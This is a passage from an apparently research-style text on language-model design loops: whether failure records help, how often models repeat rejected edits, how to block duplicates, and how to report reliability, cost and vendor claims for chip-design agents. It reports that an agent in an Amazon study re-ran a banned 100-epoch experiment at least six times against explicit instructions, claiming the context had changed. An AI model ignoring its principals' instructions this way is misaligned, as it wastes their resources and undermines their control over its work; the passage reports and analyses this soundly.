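| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% correct | 63.2% correct |

Training with failures helped when successes were scarce, but the simpler method did better with ten times as many successes. We can't tell from the experiment how much of either difference is due to the failures, because the training method changed along with the data. Toniato and colleagues also generated the failures by moving one atom of the correct product to a wrong position, rather than taking them from laboratory results.

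They repeated the comparison on real laboratory data, where a yield of 1% or less counted as a failure. With few successes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on validation data from 61.0% to 64.4%. On the final test, which counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its ten best guesses, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 44.1%.

IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* reports an improvement of over 10% compared with the patent-trained model before any tuning on failures. Compared with fine-tuning on the 22 successes, the relative gain was about 7%.

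None of these studies deleted failures from engineering data, such as records of chip layouts, wings or structures, so their figures can't be used to estimate the loss in an engineering loop. The earlier comparison of wing optimisers can't provide that estimate either, because the optimisers differed in more than their use of failures.

### When recorded failures mislead

Records of failed trials are useful only if they correctly identify what failed. Coley points out that chemists sometimes can't tell whether a reaction failed because of its chemistry or because of a mistake in the set-up. For example, a published reaction can fail because nobody dried the flask in an oven. Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, add that robots handling tiny volumes of liquid make dispensing errors, which matter most when a reaction barely works.

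If faulty equipment affects every setting equally often, it may not change which one looks best. Suppose it ruins a quarter of the trials that would have worked, and ruined trials score zero. Setting A's average falls from 18 to 13.5 and setting B's from 64 to 48, so B still looks best. But faults often come in batches. If a blocked nozzle ruins six of the eight B trials that would have worked, B's average drops to 16, below A's 18. The loop may then stop testing B and never collect the results that would correct the mistake.

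A rule against proposing the same design twice makes this worse, because one false failure can permanently bar a good design. The grading-service outage in the wing study produced false failures. A loop should record the cause of each failure where it can. After several failures in a row, it can also rerun a design that is known to work. If that fails too, the equipment is probably at fault.

Even accurately recorded failures can cause problems if they far outnumber the successes. Suppose 95 of 100 reactions yield nothing and the other five each yield 80%. A model that always predicts zero yield has an average error of only 4 percentage points, but it fails to identify any of the five reactions that work.

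Ismail and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They trained a simple model on a dataset with many low and zero yields and tested it on 187 new reactions. It predicted yields below 50% for all of them, including many whose actual yields were much higher. The average error was about 30 percentage points for a product with similar numbers of high and low yields and about 15 for one with mostly low yields, although the model was just as poor at recognising high-yielding reactions for the second product.

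One remedy is to give rare results more weight during training. Ismail and colleagues tried a version of this on four datasets and found no significant effect on the average error. They acknowledge that the average could have hidden an improvement on the rare high yields. They recommend reporting errors across the whole range of yields, so that a model can't look accurate just by predicting failure.

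## Do language-model loops learn from the failures they are shown?

Unlike a surrogate model, a language model can use records of failed trials without any training, because the loop can add them to the text the model reads before its next proposal. Seven studies from 2026 tested this or reported how it worked in practice. Two of their loops searched for optimisation programs, one worked on scientific coding and numerical simulation, and four tuned machine-learning systems, so none designed a physical product.

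### Better results with failure records

*Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad, 2026) describes MEMOIR, a loop that writes programs for planning problems such as scheduling aircraft landings or packing containers. The language model picks an algorithm and writes a program, and the loop runs it on practice cases. The model repairs the program until one version works on every case, then tries to improve it. After at most five versions, the loop starts a new branch with a different algorithm. It can test 16 programs in total.

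Within a branch, the model sees a record of every earlier version, with its result and a diagnosis. When the branch ends, the model condenses these records into a short entry on the algorithm, how it failed and what later branches should avoid.

Haji and colleagues measured the value of the failures by running a version that stored only valid programs within each branch. Across seven problems, the average score fell from 73.0 to 64.6, where 100 means that a program matches the best known solutions. The share of test cases with a valid solution fell from 96.7% to 89.9%. Removing all the records within branches lowered the average score to 60.9. Storing only valid programs therefore provided 3.7 of the 12.1 points gained by storing the full records.

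The score fell on six of the seven problems, but validity fell on only two, from 90% to 62% on crew scheduling and from 100% to 80% on vehicle routing. The vehicle routing drop may come from a single test case, because every validity figure for that problem is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there were only five cases.

Three repeats of the full system on four of the problems varied by about 1 point, far less than the 8.4-point loss. But those four didn't include the two problems with the largest losses, and a version without failure records could vary more. The loop also starts each repair from a stored invalid program, so deleting those programs may have removed useful drafts as well as warnings.

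Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, gives the job of writing failure records to a separate agent, called the curator. It reads the code, output and notes that a failed attempt left behind, so it doesn't depend only on the first agent's account of what went wrong. The main fields are:

| Field | What the curator enters |
|---|---|
| Attempted route | What the agent tried |
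| Observation | What happened |
| Layer | Whether the fault lay in the code, the communication or the method |
| Scope | Whether the failure is local, limited to certain conditions or general |
| Degree | How the attempt fell short, for example contradicted, partial, inconclusive or unstable |
| Action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
| Risk | How much harm the failure could do, up to false progress |
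| Rationale and alternative | Why the attempt failed and what to try instead |

The next agent must adopt or reject each record and give a reason. Wang tested this on 38 scientific coding tasks that a script could grade.

| What the agent could read | Tasks solved | Size of the added text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, nothing added | 12 (31.6%) | none |
| New attempt, nothing added | 12 (31.6%) | none |
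| One record of one failed attempt | 14 (36.8%) | 296 |
| Code and errors from earlier attempts, over three rounds | 17 (44.7%) | 1,109 |
| One record of three failed rounds | 18 (47.4%) | 795 |

The first gain is only two tasks, which could be chance. If only two tasks changed and the record made no difference, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time. The method in the last row beats the one above it by one task, but it also includes a fourth attempt. It used about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for three rounds with the raw errors, because the curator has to read the failed attempts too.

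One task suggests how a record can help. The agent had to map one person's brain signals to another's. It tried three neural networks, changing the batch size and the architecture after each failure, and all three ran out of time. The curator identified the common cause as heavy computation on an ordinary processor and recommended linear regression. The next attempt used it and passed.

In a second experiment, Wang built a bank of 58 records from simulations of interacting waves, 43 of them about failures. Agents then had up to three rounds to solve each of three new problems. They solved none without the bank, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. If the failure records had no effect, three differences in outcome between runs with them and runs without the bank would all favour the records by chance one time in eight.

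The bank already partly covered one of those problems, which involved a bore, a moving step in the flow. The agent noted that one record covered exactly the same starting bore and gave an amount of viscosity that had kept the simulation stable. The agent was therefore reusing a known fix, which is a good use of a record but weaker evidence of learning from failure.

The bank was less reliable on a second system of equations. Without records, agents solved none of the four problems. They solved two with the bank from the first system and three with records from the second. On one problem, the first system's bank led an agent to a method that smooths the solution in the first system but has the opposite effect in the second. Agents without records had also failed that problem, so the bank didn't turn a success into a failure.

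### Rejected changes that remain favourites

A loop's results can improve even if its model repeats changes that have already failed. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) directly measured whether a model avoids such changes, using a loop in which every repeat is easy to identify. A language model tries to improve a second AI model that operates phone apps from screenshots. At each turn, it chooses one of 40 possible edits, mostly to the second model's instructions or to how the screen appears. The loop tests the edit on 60 practice items and keeps it if accuracy rises by more than 2 percentage points.

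The history lists each edit, the resulting accuracy, whether the loop kept the edit, and two items that the second model got wrong. The loop also stores every test result, so if the model proposes the same edit to the same version again, it gets the same result and no new information.

Three openly available models each ran 12 loops of 30 turns. In 28% to 63% of their valid turns, they repeated a combination of edit and version that the loop had already tested. At 63%, a 30-turn loop tests about 11 new combinations.

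Half of the loops showed the model only the last eight attempts, so some repeats were of rejected edits it could no longer see. The third column below counts only rejections that were still visible. The second column gives the same models' results on a fixed probe, a prepared history containing 8 or 16 rejected edits.

| Model | Chose a rejected edit in the fixed probe | Chose a visible rejected edit in its own loops | Turns spent on combinations already tested |
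|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 60 | 56 of 286 (20%) | 103 of 324 (32%) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5 of 60 (8%) | 215 of 325 (66%) | 226 of 357 (63%) |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0 of 60 | 58 of 313 (19%) | 98 of 350 (28%) |

The fixed probe missed the problem because most of its rejected edits were random, and the model was unlikely to choose them anyway. Only one was the model's top choice, and the model could avoid it by choosing another edit it ranked highly. In a real loop, the rejected edits are the model's own earlier choices, and whatever led it to choose them may still apply after they fail a test.

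To test whether seeing the history reduces repeated failures, Chen and colleagues took 120 saved points from the loops, deleted the history and asked the models to choose again. The models chose an edit that the loop had already rejected in 51% of these choices, compared with 30% when they could read the history. The history therefore reduced repeats on average, and by a large amount for Gemma and Qwen, but it increased them by 31 percentage points for Mistral.

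The group then changed what the models read at the same saved points:

| Change to the text | Change in the rate of re-proposal, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove the examples of failed items | −17 |
| Replace those examples with unrelated text of similar length | −7 |
| Add a list of the edits already in use or rejected, without saying why they are listed | −6 |
| Add the same list and state that the edits are in use or rejected | −21 |
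| Add that statement and "Do not propose any of them" | −27 |

Removing evidence of failure reduces repeats, possibly because a failed item looks like a problem to fix, so the model proposes the edit that seems to fix it, even if the loop has just rejected that edit. When the models repeated an edit, they often gave this kind of reason and seldom said they were deliberately retrying it. But when the group moved the examples to different entries in the history, the models' choices didn't shift to match.

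The effect also differed by model. Removing the examples hardly affected Gemma. It cut Mistral's repeat rate by 31 points, but replacing the examples with unrelated text cut the rate by only 4, so the amount of text probably mattered more than its content for Mistral. The same replacement cut Qwen's repeat rate by 21 points, which suggests that the content mattered for Qwen.

Stating that the edits had been rejected worked more consistently, lowering re-proposal in all three models by 11 to 22 points compared with the unexplained list. The explicit ban lowered it slightly further, almost entirely because of Mistral, but this further drop narrowly missed the group's threshold for statistical significance.

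Models that reason at length before answering may repeat rejected edits less often. In a separate comparison, a reasoning version of another Qwen model chose a rejected edit at 2 of 40 saved points, while the ordinary version did so at 18. The versions were also trained differently, so the extra reasoning may not be the only cause.

These results all come from one list of edits and a few mid-sized models. The added sentences changed one proposal at a time, so the experiment can't show whether a whole loop would end with a better result.

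### Repeats in longer projects

In a long project, an agent can repeat a failed experiment even after being explicitly told not to. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One system's instruction file included a warning that training for 100 epochs (100 passes through the data) caused overfitting, and an instruction not to test it again. The agent re-tested it at least six times. It typically justified such repeats by claiming that the context had changed.

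In the other system, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. In about five of more than 60 experiments, agents reran configurations already recorded as failures, wasting roughly 45 to 95 hours of running time.

These repeats make up less than a tenth of the experiments, well below the 28% to 63% in the phone-app loops. The figures aren't comparable, because the Amazon agents could write almost any change, while the phone-app loops chose from 40. People also counted only the Amazon incidents they noticed, while the phone-app test matched every proposal automatically. The position of the ban may also matter, though neither study tested this. In the phone-app test, the ban came just before the question and named each rejected edit, while the Amazon ban was one line in a file of instructions and accumulated findings.

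*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared three kinds of memory: none, a summary of earlier trials, and a summary with reasons for the failures. The plain summary led to the fewest repeated bad proposals in two of three runs on a task that classifies detector signals, but not on an artificial task. If all three were equally good, a given one would still come first in at least two of three runs about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence about whether summaries help in general.

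The same study gives clearer evidence about what a loop should save. A separate program, which the agent could not overrule, recorded every trial and decided whether to keep each change. In a matched comparison, a loop that logged only successful trials left no record of 43 of its 50 trials.

### Helping without preventing repeats

The positive and negative results are compatible because the studies mostly measured different things. Haji and colleagues and Wang measured how good the final programs were or how many problems the agents solved, while Chen and colleagues measured how often models repeated themselves. A loop needs only one good design, so it can repeat itself often and still do well if its other proposals improve.

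Suppose a loop has $n$ turns, a share $r$ of them are repeats, and each new trial has a chance $q$ of producing a good design. If the trials are independent, the chance of finding at least one good design is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{n(1-r)}$$

If a 30-turn loop runs without failure records, 30% of its turns are repeats, and each new trial has a 5% chance of success, it makes 21 new trials and finds a good design 66% of the time. If records raise the chance of success to 10% but also raise the share of repeats to 40%, the loop makes 18 new trials and finds a good design 85% of the time. With no repeats and the chance of success still at 5%, it would find one 79% of the time.

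In the brain-signal task, the record led the agent to a better method, which is the first kind of gain. A sentence that marks edits as rejected mainly provides the second kind.

### Choosing what the model reads

A loop doesn't have to show the model everything it stores. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a program-writing loop that logs every program and its result. The model keeps a short set of notes, which it rewrites at each turn. Before making a proposal, it can retrieve up to five items from the log, such as the code of an earlier program or its full test output.

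The group compared this arrangement with others on nine tasks. Some of the tasks came from electronic design automation, which is the closest any of the seven studies comes to hardware design. Each score is a fraction of the best result any arrangement achieved on that task.

| What the model could read | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and selected items from the log | 0.998 | $0.14 |
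| Selected items, but no notes carried forward | 0.979 | $0.14 |
| Every previous program and result | 0.949 | $0.32 |
| Notes and the best previous program | 0.941 | $0.15 |
| Notes only | 0.906 | $0.15 |
| No memory | 0.873 | $0.12 |

Reading the history selectively worked better than showing the model all of it, at less than half the cost. Showing the full history still worked much better than providing no memory, so it helps, but inefficiently. The comparison used one language model for 30 turns per task, and small differences in the table may not appear with other models.

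Exact records of earlier attempts can be useful many turns later. In a longer run on a geometry problem, Yuan and colleagues' loop set a new best score at turn 33 and failed to beat it in the next 43 attempts. At turn 77, the model retrieved the program from turn 33, added two search steps and improved the score slightly. A summary might have preserved the idea behind that program but lost the code.

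*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) also found that a few relevant records worked better than many. Its loop improves the code that trains a machine-learning model. The agent proposes five changes, and a language-model judge compares them in pairs to decide which one to run. For each proposed change, the judge sees only the most similar past attempts, each described in one line that says what was changed and whether it worked.

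They tested the judge on pairs of past changes with known results. In most pairs, one change had worked and the other hadn't. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it chose the same change both times. These are the results for cases in which the loop had already accepted at least three successful changes:

| History the judge could read | Accuracy of the consistent answers | Share of pairs with a consistent answer |
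|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 85% |
| Full history | 70.8% | 80% |
| The model's reflections on earlier attempts | 74.1% | 90% |
| Summary of the history | 80.9% | 78% |
| Similar attempts only | 83.5% | 77% |
| Similar attempts, failures removed | 78.9% | 82% |
| Similar attempts, successes removed | 76.1% | 74% |
| Similar attempts, with recorded reasons for failure | 80.6% | 77% |

Without history, the judge did only slightly better than chance on these pairs. Giving it the full history helped, and giving it only a small, relevant part helped more. Both successes and failures contributed. The relevant part also did better than a summary, but by so little that another test could reverse the result.

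Access to past attempts also helped in complete loops. Ji and Ding ran five repeats of 100 experiments each on a small language model. Choosing among several proposals without memory improved the model by 8.4% on average, compared with 10.7% when the judge could read similar past attempts. The version with memory did better in every repeat.

Reasons for failure made this judge less accurate, but agents did well with Wang's records, which include such reasons. The difference may be due to the models' jobs. The judge only had to choose between two changes that someone had already described, while the agent in the brain-signal task had to think of a new approach. An explanation of the failure is more likely to help with the second job. This is a guess, because nobody has compared short and detailed records on both jobs within the same loop. In the meantime, a loop can save the details and show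 them only when the model needs to repair something.

### Blocking exact duplicates

A prompt can ask a model not to repeat a trial, but a script can prevent it. Before each evaluation, the script does the following:

1. It writes the candidate in a standard form, so that "50" and "50.0", or the same settings in a different order, count as the same design.
2. It combines the candidate with everything else that could affect the result, such as the version it modifies, the evaluator's version and settings, and the test data.
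3. It searches the log for that combination. If it finds a match, it returns the stored result and asks for another candidate.
4. Otherwise, it runs the evaluation and stores the result, whether the trial succeeds or fails.

The second step matters because an edit that fails on one version of a design can work on another. If the script compared only the names of edits, it would keep blocking a failed edit even after the loop had changed the design.

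When the model chooses from a list, the script can hide the edits already tested on the current version. This is more reliable than asking the model again. The phone-app loops used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so the same prompt would often produce the same rejected choice.

Blocking repeats would let all 30 turns test something new, instead of about 11 in the worst case. But the extra trials might be less promising, because the model would be choosing edits it had ranked lower. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of filter for loops that must never repeat a trial, but they didn't test one, and none of the other experiments described here isolates its effect on the final design.

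Exact matching works well for designs with a few settings, such as the circuits in SABLE, where one recorded failure was repeatedly submitting the same design. It works less well for program code, because two programs can do the same thing with different text. It also misses near-repeats among designs with many continuous dimensions. For example, a wing with 38 dimensions counts as new if one of them changes by a thousandth of a millimetre.

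The script could instead block any design too similar to a failed one, but this can also exclude good designs. Of the changes that Ji and Ding's loops kept, 87% belonged to families that had also produced failures. One such family was weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 didn't help, so the loop reversed the change, but raising it to 0.25, then 0.30, then 0.35 helped each time.

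The 87% is an upper limit on the share of changes that a ban on whole families would have blocked, because some of those changes may have come before their family's first failure. A high figure is also unsurprising when families are broad. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, a family with five attempts has a 97% chance of containing at least one failure. Banning every family after its first failure would therefore soon leave the loop with little to try.

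### When to retry a failed design

Repeating a failed experiment exactly can be worthwhile when the evaluator is noisy, because a good design can fail by chance. Chandran and colleagues scored one of their models on customer purchases from 11 dates. It found the customer's next purchase 6.18% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points between dates. If a change improved that average by 0.3 percentage points but the loop tested the old and new versions on different dates, the new version would look no better about 22% of the time, assuming normal and independent variation. Testing both versions on the same dates would remove much of this error and often use fewer resources than repeating failed experiments later.

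Even with noise, a new idea is often a better use of a trial than a retry. Suppose that one in five proposed changes improves the score by 1 point and the rest have no effect. The measured improvement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the loop keeps a change if it measures an improvement above 0.5. It will reject 31% of the good changes and 69% of the useless ones. The chance that a rejected change is good is then

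$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.31}{0.2 \times 0.31 + 0.8 \times 0.69} \approx 0.10$$

A new proposal has a 20% chance of being good, compared with 10% for one rejected once and about 5% for one rejected twice. Retrying a rejected proposal therefore makes sense mainly when the loop is running out of good new ideas.

A change that fails by more is also less likely to be good. In the same example, a change that measured 0.4, just below the threshold, has an 18% chance of being good, while one that measured −2 has a 2% chance. The record should therefore include the score as well as whether the change passed.

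A retry is also reasonable when the fault wasn't in the design. In the geometry problem, a program for arranging points symmetrically crashed because it supplied nine limits for ten parameters. Yuan and colleagues' loop recorded this as a coding error and kept the idea. The model corrected the limits on the next turn, and the best score rose from 0.883 to 0.894. In one of the Amazon runs, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluator couldn't finish within its 600-second limit. Wong discovered that some campaigns had not reset properly between trials, so those campaigns had to run again.

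Finally, the conditions may have changed. The Amazon team re-tested earlier design decisions on a larger dataset before relying on them there. More data can also reduce overfitting, so a permanent ban on 100 epochs could eventually block a useful trial. The agent's claim that the context had changed is sometimes a good reason for a retry, but the loop should check it. If the failure record includes the dataset size and model version, a script can compare them with the current ones and allow the retry only if something relevant has changed.

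## How should the reliability of a design loop be measured and reported?

One good design shows that a loop can succeed, but anyone deciding whether to use it also needs to know how often it succeeds and at what cost. In *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming*, Reddi proposes a test for the whole process, including the people who set up the task, repair failures and approve the result. To pass, the process must produce better designs than a credible alternative at a comparable total cost, and this advantage must hold up under deliberate attempts to break it. It can also pass by producing designs that are almost as good for much less money.

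The test has three possible verdicts: supported, unsupported and unresolved. A claim stays unresolved if, for example, the study had no credible baseline, left out important costs or covered too few tasks. Reddi applies the test to the book's own simulator study of arithmetic grids. With the same number of simulator runs, the model did no better than a fixed rule, and he leaves the broader claim about the book's method unresolved. He presents his reporting scheme as a proposal that other organisations still need to test.

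### What a report should contain

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every trial, including crashes, timeouts and retries | The loop looks cheaper and more dependable than it is |
| Model calls, tool runs, computing time and hours of human help | An engineer's repairs pass for the loop's own work |
| Versions of the model, prompts and tools, plus settings and random seeds | Nobody can tell why a second attempt gives a different result |
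| The result of each repeated run as well as the average | An average hides a mixture of excellent and useless runs |
| A strong conventional method given the same resources | Extra computing time passes for a better method |
| The strictest check that each design passed | A design that compiles passes for one that works |

If an attempt at a design times out and is retried, both attempts count toward the cost, but only one design counts as tried.

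Exact versions can be hard to record, because a company can change a language model without changing its name. If no fixed version is available, Reddi recommends recording the date of use and stating that nobody can repeat the run exactly. Seeds matter for conventional tools too. Total negative slack varied fourfold across the six simulated-annealing runs on Ariane, which differed only in their seed.

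Running ten tasks 100 times each still gives a sample of only ten tasks. Teams should also report how many prompts and settings they tried. Picking the best of 30 prompts tends to inflate the chosen prompt's score, just as picking the best of many designs does, so the final comparison needs new tasks.

The most useful check is whether the next tool or engineer can use the design. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 chip-design agents from this point of view. For example, the layout stage should reject an agent's smaller circuit if it no longer does the same thing as the original. The survey also separates intermediate results from final ones. CorrectBench, which generates test programs for circuits, reports 88.85% success for its self-validation step, but only 70.13% of its final test programs passed.

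### Averages that leave out failed runs

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, tested agents that write machine-learning programs to make predictions from tables of data. They ran one of these agents, AIDE, ten times on each of nine tasks, with two hours and 22 processor cores per run. AIDE produced no valid result in 17 of the 90 runs.

Many of the failures came from repeating the same errors. AIDE develops several versions of a program in separate branches and doesn't pass information about errors from one branch to another. In one run, only two of the 74 programs it wrote worked, because it kept using a setting that the installed software no longer accepted.

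Au and colleagues added a list of known errors and fixes that all branches could read, and all 90 runs then produced a valid result. But on one of the tasks, the original agent still had the higher average score:

| | Original agent | Agent with shared error list |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid result | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average score of those runs | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Runs that scored at least 0.968 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

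The original agent's average leaves out its four failures. The improved agent's average includes one poor run that scored 0.941, and without that run it would have been slightly ahead. The original agent had the higher average on three of the nine tasks, including the two on which it failed most often. One of the three was almost a tie.

Au and colleagues say that averaging over successful runs is common and warn that it hides these failures. The same caution applies to the average lift-to-drag ratios in the wing study, which cover only searches that ended with a working wing.

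Counting each failure as zero would change the averages to 0.58 and 0.97. That may exaggerate the difference if the user can run the agent again. It is clearer to report the share of runs that finished and their scores, or the share of all runs that reached a required score. The required score should be set before the experiment, unlike the 0.968 in the table, which is only an illustration.

Leaving out failures distorts running times too. Suppose three runs finish in one hour each and two reach a two-hour limit without finishing. The average time to finish is one hour for the three finished runs, but it must be more than 1.4 hours for all five.

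### Success in one run and success in every run

If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, then over $k$ runs

$$\Pr(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \Pr(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If a design loop succeeds in 60% of runs, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 99%, but the chance that all five succeed is only 8%. Reporting "99% success" without explaining the calculation could easily mislead a reader who plans to run the loop once.

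The first measure, called pass@$k$, suits a user who can check all $k$ designs and keep a good one. If each strict check costs $200, checking five designs costs $1,000. A user who can't check the designs and picks one at random still has only a 60% chance of getting a good one. Given the silent-failure rates for mechanical parts, the agent's own claim of success is a poor substitute for a check. The chance that all runs succeed matters more when a loop has to work unattended every night.

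More attempts often help less than the formula predicts, because some tasks are much harder than others. According to Liu and colleagues, an agent called MenTeR solved an average of 84.2% of 24 analog-circuit tasks with one attempt and 89.2% with up to five. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, MenTeR would have solved 99.99% with up to five. About two thirds of the single-attempt failures probably came from tasks that MenTeR didn't solve in any of its five attempts.

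A success rate from a few runs is also imprecise. If a loop succeeds in six of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 26% to 88%.

### Cost per verified design

The cost of a verified design should include all the work that didn't produce one:

$$\text{cost per verified design} = \frac{N c_{\text{trial}} + M c_{\text{check}} + H}{V}$$

$N$ is the number of trials, $M$ the number of strict checks, $H$ the cost of human help and $V$ the number of designs that pass. The two $c$ terms are the costs of one trial and one strict check.

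Suppose a loop runs 100 trials at $10 each and sends the best 20 designs to a strict check at $200 each, and five pass. The trials cost $1,000 and the checks $4,000, so each verified design costs $1,000. Counting only the five successful trials and their checks gives $210 per design, about a fifth of the real cost.

The full calculation also shows that the largest expense was the 15 strict checks that ended in rejection. They cost $3,000, more than everything else combined. A better quick test that sent only ten designs to the strict check, including the same five good ones, would lower the cost per design from $1,000 to $600. Making the trials free would lower it only to $800.

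Human help can raise the cost per design considerably. If an engineer spends 20 hours at $100 an hour repairing files and reading error messages, it rises to $1,400. The set-up cost per design depends on how many verified designs the loop eventually produces. Spending $50,000 on set-up adds $1,000 per design if the loop produces 50, but only $100 if it produces 500.

Five successes in 20 checked designs are also too few to estimate the pass rate precisely. If the designs are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Over many similar batches, the cost without human help could therefore average anywhere from roughly $510 to $2,900 per design.

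*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* recommends reporting the amount of each resource used as well as any total in money, because an hour of expert review and an hour of computing are different resources. Prices also change, and another company may pay much less for the same software licence. The studies in Liu and colleagues' survey use measures such as elapsed time and the number of samples, repair rounds, tokens and tool calls. These are useful, but a loop that uses few tokens per attempt can still use many per working design if it needs many attempts.

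Claims about speed should also account for the tasks a design loop fails to complete. Liu and colleagues report that MEIC, an agent that debugs circuit code, repairs 78% of functional faults and is up to 48 times faster than experienced engineers. If engineers then had to repair the other 22% at their normal speed, the whole job would be only about four times faster, even at the full 48-fold speedup. This assumes that all faults take engineers equally long, but the ones the agent can't repair may well take longer.

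### A baseline with the same resources

The cost per verified design is most informative when compared with that of another method. If a conventional optimiser produces equally good designs for $900 each, the loop is slightly worse at $1,000. The incomplete figure of $210 would have made the loop appear to cost less than a quarter as much as the optimiser.

Reddi asks for a design loop to be compared with the strongest practical alternative, which may be an established optimiser, a simple rule or a team of engineers. Few engineers would choose random search for real work, but it is worth including because a learned method that can't beat it has learned nothing useful. The loop and the alternative need the same starting information, access to the same tests and a similar amount of tuning. The comparison is unfair if a team spends months improving its agent's prompts but leaves the optimiser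 on default settings.

The choice of baseline can change a result even within one study. Au and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, which chooses the next program to improve by favouring branches that have done well while still sometimes trying uncertain ones. They report that it cut failed runs from 33 to 15 out of 90.

The agent with 33 failures was a modified version of AIDE that started with 20 draft programs instead of five. It was a reasonable control because the version with Thompson sampling also started with 20. But the original AIDE had only 17 failures, so the extra drafts may have caused additional failures that Thompson sampling then removed. With all the changes, the agent had only two fewer failures in 90 runs than the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

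### What the chip-design companies claim

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate chip-design software, and all three sold or announced AI agents in 2026. Cadence's ChipStack writes, tests and debugs circuit code. Synopsys's AgentEngineer products cover work from interpreting a specification to preparing a chip for manufacture. Siemens's Fuse agent coordinates at least nine of the company's tools, and its Questa One toolkit contains five agents for writing and checking circuit code.

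*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a similar loop in products from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens: an agent proposes a change, and an established tool tests it. Cadence's agents use its Xcelium simulator and Jasper formal-proof tool. Synopsys's agents can run Fusion Compiler, which turns circuit code into a physical layout. Siemens's agents can use Questa to verify circuit code and Calibre to check a finished layout.

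This is a safeguard because these tools don't rely on the agent's own claims. But Cadence's and Synopsys's agents also generate tests for the circuits they write, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the circuit and its tests, as with Mohammed's processors.

The main published claims are:

| Company | Claim | What the figure covers | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster, five weeks to under a day | One round of circuit-code validation | Cadence, from an Nvidia deployment (who measured it is not stated) |
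| Cadence | Up to 10 times | Early design and verification tasks | Cadence |
| Cadence | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, a customer |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster, with 20% more coverage | Validating circuit code, compared with its own workflow without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified circuit code, compared with a team taking four to six months | Synopsys |
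| Synopsys | 25% to 40% | Debugging time in early evaluations | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing circuit code | Fujitsu, a customer |
| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Characterising a library of standard circuit parts | Siemens |

None of these figures comes from an independent test. Tom's Hardware found that every speedup claim came from the companies or their customers. AMD, which was evaluating Synopsys's debugging agents, endorsed them without publishing an analysis. Liu and colleagues' academic survey describes the commercial products from press releases and product briefs, so it isn't independent evidence either.

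Readers also can't use the figures to rank the companies, because they cover different tasks and use different baselines. Even for one company, the figures range widely. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* notes that the 30% productivity gain in Synopsys's announcement was the top of Fujitsu's 10% to 30% range.

A large speedup on one task can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Estimates cited earlier put checking at 60% to 70% of the cost and schedule of chip development. If all of that work ran 50 times faster and nothing else changed, the whole schedule would shrink by a factor of only 2.4 to 3.2. Synopsys's figure of 2 to 5 times for the longer path from specification to verified code is therefore easier to reconcile with the speedup of a whole project than its figure of 50 times.

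A shorter elapsed time does not necessarily mean less work. Cadence says each engineer can use its agents to run hundreds of simulations. If a job that took 35 days on one machine finishes in a day on 35 machines, it is 35 times faster but uses just as much computing time. A fair baseline would give the existing automated workflow the same number of machines and licences.

To calculate a cost per verified design, a customer would also need to know how many runs failed, how many hours engineers spent helping and how many faults they found later. The published figures don't include these numbers. One customer told Synopsys that Synopsys's agents used half as many tokens per task as the customer's own. If they also solved half as many tasks, they would use the same number of tokens per solved task.

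The claims that these agents improve chip design as a whole are unresolved under Reddi's definitions. The gains could still be real, and customers who can check their own project records may have better evidence than outsiders. Intel, MediaTek and Samsung have endorsed Synopsys's agents without giving results. Synopsys reports more than 50 customer engagements and plans to make the agents generally available by the end of 2026.

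Companies' autonomy ratings cannot replace reliability figures. Cadence and Synopsys both claim Level 5, but each uses its own scale. A Cadence director called the company's demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and rated most of its agent technology as advanced Level 4. Synopsys describes its agents as Level 5 even though people still set their limits and approve the most important steps.

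It is unclear how much human help is required. According to Tom's Hardware, no company has said when its agents stop retrying and ask an engineer. Without knowing this, a customer can't predict how much an unsuccessful run will cost.
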